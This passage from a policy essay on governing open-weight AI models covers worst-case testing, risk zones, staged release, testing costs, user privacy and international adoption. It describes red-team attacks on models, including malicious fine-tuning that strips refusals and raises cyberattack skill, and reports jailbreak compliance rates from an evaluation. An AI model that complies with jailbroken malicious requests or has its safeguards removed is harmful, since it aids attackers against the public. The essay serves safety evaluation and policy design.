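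| Staged release | (11) How to stop attackers from reconstructing withheld layers; (12) how to make models split between user and developer fast enough; (13) whether hardware locks or encryption are practical |
| Tracing models | (14) How to make watermarks last; (15) how to trace family trees at scale, including merged models; (16) how to make proof of training affordable |

The four problems with worst-case tests matter most for the release decision, since a poor test can put a dangerous model in the green zone. Developers can still run useful tests while researchers work on these problems, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. For now, a sensible standard would require developers to try several kinds of attack, publish the settings and report the strongest result. Certifying a model as "tamper-proof" would be premature, because nobody has a reliable way to test that claim.

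Casper and colleagues limited their list to technical problems with distinct implications for open weights, so it does not cover deployers' logs, incident reports or ordinary security. The omission does not mean those parts are easy. Their main obstacles are money, law and willingness to cooperate.

### One model from test result to release decision

Suppose a developer has trained a model to write software, and a standards body has set limits on a 100-point test of cyberattack skill. For closed models, the yellow zone begins at 60 and the red zone at 80. For open models, they begin at 50 and 70. The body judges each model by the upper end of its score's plausible range. These numbers are invented because Tse and colleagues do not give any.

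| Test | Score and plausible range | Zone for open release | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model with its refusals intact | 35 (31–39) | None yet | Run a worst-case test |
| After the developer's malicious training | 58 (54–62) | Yellow | Let selected defenders use it on the developer's servers |
| After a vetted outside team trains it further | 66 (61–71) | Red | Suspend the release |
| A retrained version, after the same team attacks it | 45 (41–49) | Green | Publish the weights |

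The first score would put the model in the green zone if the developer kept it closed and its safeguards worked, but that score is of little use for judging an open release. The developer's own attack puts the model in the yellow zone, so defenders get access while the weights stay private.

The outside team then finds a more effective way to train the model. The model's central score of 66 is below the red line, but the top of the range is above it. The developer suspends the release, returns to an earlier version of the model and repeats the final training without most of the exercises in writing attack code.

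The outside team has to attack this new version too, because further training could restore the missing skill, much as Z.ai's fine-tuning improved GLM-5.2. If the team raised the new version's score back to 66, the developer would have to keep it on a hosted service or train another model. In this example the team fails, so the developer can publish the new version.

Better defences could also change the decision. If software companies fixed most of the flaws that the original model could exploit, the standards body might raise the red line from 70 to 75. The original model, with its upper estimate of 71, would then fall in the yellow zone, so the developer could resume staged access but not publish the weights.

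The developer would repeat this process for biology and other serious risks, and the release decision would depend on the worst result. A model that is harmless in biology should not be allowed a higher risk of enabling cyberattacks.

### The cost to small developers and the advantage to large ones

A fixed testing cost burdens small developers most. If full worst-case testing cost $1 million, it would add 1 per cent to a $100 million training budget but 50 per cent to a $2 million one. Limiting the strictest duties to models near the frontier avoids much of this problem. Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that, among the ten most downloaded open text models, some had about 400 times as many parameters as others, so one rule for all of them would make little sense.

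Tse and colleagues propose standard tests for open models that match the best closed ones, and outside audits for any that exceed them. Models well below that level would need only simplified tests. A small team could still create a dangerous derivative by fine-tuning a leading model. To assess the derivative, the team could reuse the original developer's results and test only what it had changed. Public test centres could provide the computing power.

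Rules on liability and licensing could do more damage. Open Future's *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* discusses a policy brief that considers two rules particularly difficult for open developers. One would make them liable for harm that other people cause with their models, and the other would require a licence to develop models at all. A developer cannot easily insure itself against everything strangers might do with its model. A duty to test carefully and report honestly is more predictable, and outsiders can check whether the developer has met it.

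Large companies may still use safety rules to protect their position. Max von Thun, European director of the Open Markets Institute, thinks many of their safety concerns are sincere. But he told Tom's Hardware, in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper competitors. The article cites a Mozilla estimate that open models trailed leading closed American ones by just over four months in September 2026. According to Xinhua, the July letter supporting open weights warned that relying on a few closed models could weaken competition and create single points of failure.

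This objection is a good reason to examine who writes a standard. Four large American companies founded the forum behind the jailbreak scale, and Z.ai co-wrote a framework that covers its own products. Testers and standards bodies should include people with no financial interest in the result. The limits should also depend on a model's capabilities, regardless of who made it. Closed models should face comparable tests so that a company can't avoid scrutiny by keeping its weights private.

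### The privacy of users

Tse and colleagues expect platforms and deployers to take over identity checks and monitoring after a model is released. Applying such checks to every download would create records of which researchers, journalists and companies use which models. It would also do little to stop someone who gets a copy from another person.

Identity checks are easier to justify while a model is in the yellow zone and the developer is still deciding who may use it. Özcan and colleagues compare this arrangement to medical databases such as UK Biobank, which qualified researchers can use under security rules. Once the weights are public, a platform can check who uploads high-risk derivatives without identifying everyone who downloads an ordinary model.

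Inference hosts have a stronger reason to look at requests, because they can block misuse. They could limit the intrusion by deleting most records quickly and keeping those a classifier flags. Incident reports can often describe the method and the model without including the user's conversation. These limits would make some investigations harder, as zero-data-retention agreements already do at Anthropic.

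### A standard that only some countries follow

Partial adoption would leave a serious gap, because a single developer outside the standard could release a dangerous model to everyone. Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, and American models for 36.5 per cent, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. A standard without Chinese developers would therefore leave out the country whose open models are downloaded most.

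Countries that adopt the standard would still have some influence over developers elsewhere. The EU can restrict a model in its own market. Governments and companies can refuse to buy products built on models that lack a test report. Hugging Face could require a report before hosting the largest models, though people could turn to another platform, such as China's ModelScope. These measures would work best on developers that want foreign customers and would do little to stop a group that wants to spread a dangerous model.

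The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, proposes an incentive instead. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and leading American laboratories want Congress to protect them from it when they cooperate on security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. Laboratories that accept this protection would commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. Businesses could then plan around American releases and would have less reason to depend on Chinese ones.

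The exchange would give closed developers a reason to contribute to open models and make outside testing a condition of release. But a promised schedule could put evaluators under pressure to approve a model on time. The institute also wants the released models to be both better than Chinese alternatives and safe to publish, and admits that the range of models that meet both goals may be narrow. If Chinese models became more dangerous, American laboratories would have to publish more dangerous models to keep up. An independent evaluator would need the power to cancel a release without the laboratory losing its legal protection.

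The institute's own evidence shows that safer defaults are compatible with openness. In a 2025 CAISI evaluation it cites, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. OpenAI's open gpt-oss resisted hijacking attempts at least as well as every DeepSeek model tested. A standard could set a minimum for such defaults.

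The United States and China look unlikely to reach a full agreement soon. Neither government has signed the Paris call, nor have Google and Meta. The White House has reportedly excluded open models from its voluntary tests, and an American official has accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model to build Kimi K3. As Trump and Xi began their Washington summit on September 24, Hedlin (2026) wrote in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that open-weight models had received surprisingly little attention. He wants the United States to make safer open models a national priority so that it does not leave the field to China, which treats safety partly as a competition.

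Technical cooperation has better prospects. Concordia AI held a workshop on open-weight models in Shanghai with the American organisation FAR.AI, and Stephen Casper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology commented on a draft of the framework. Researchers in both countries could agree on how to run a worst-case test and describe an incident before their governments agree on when to stop a release. Each side could then run the same test on the other's published models without access to the other's laboratories, though it could not test models the other kept secret.
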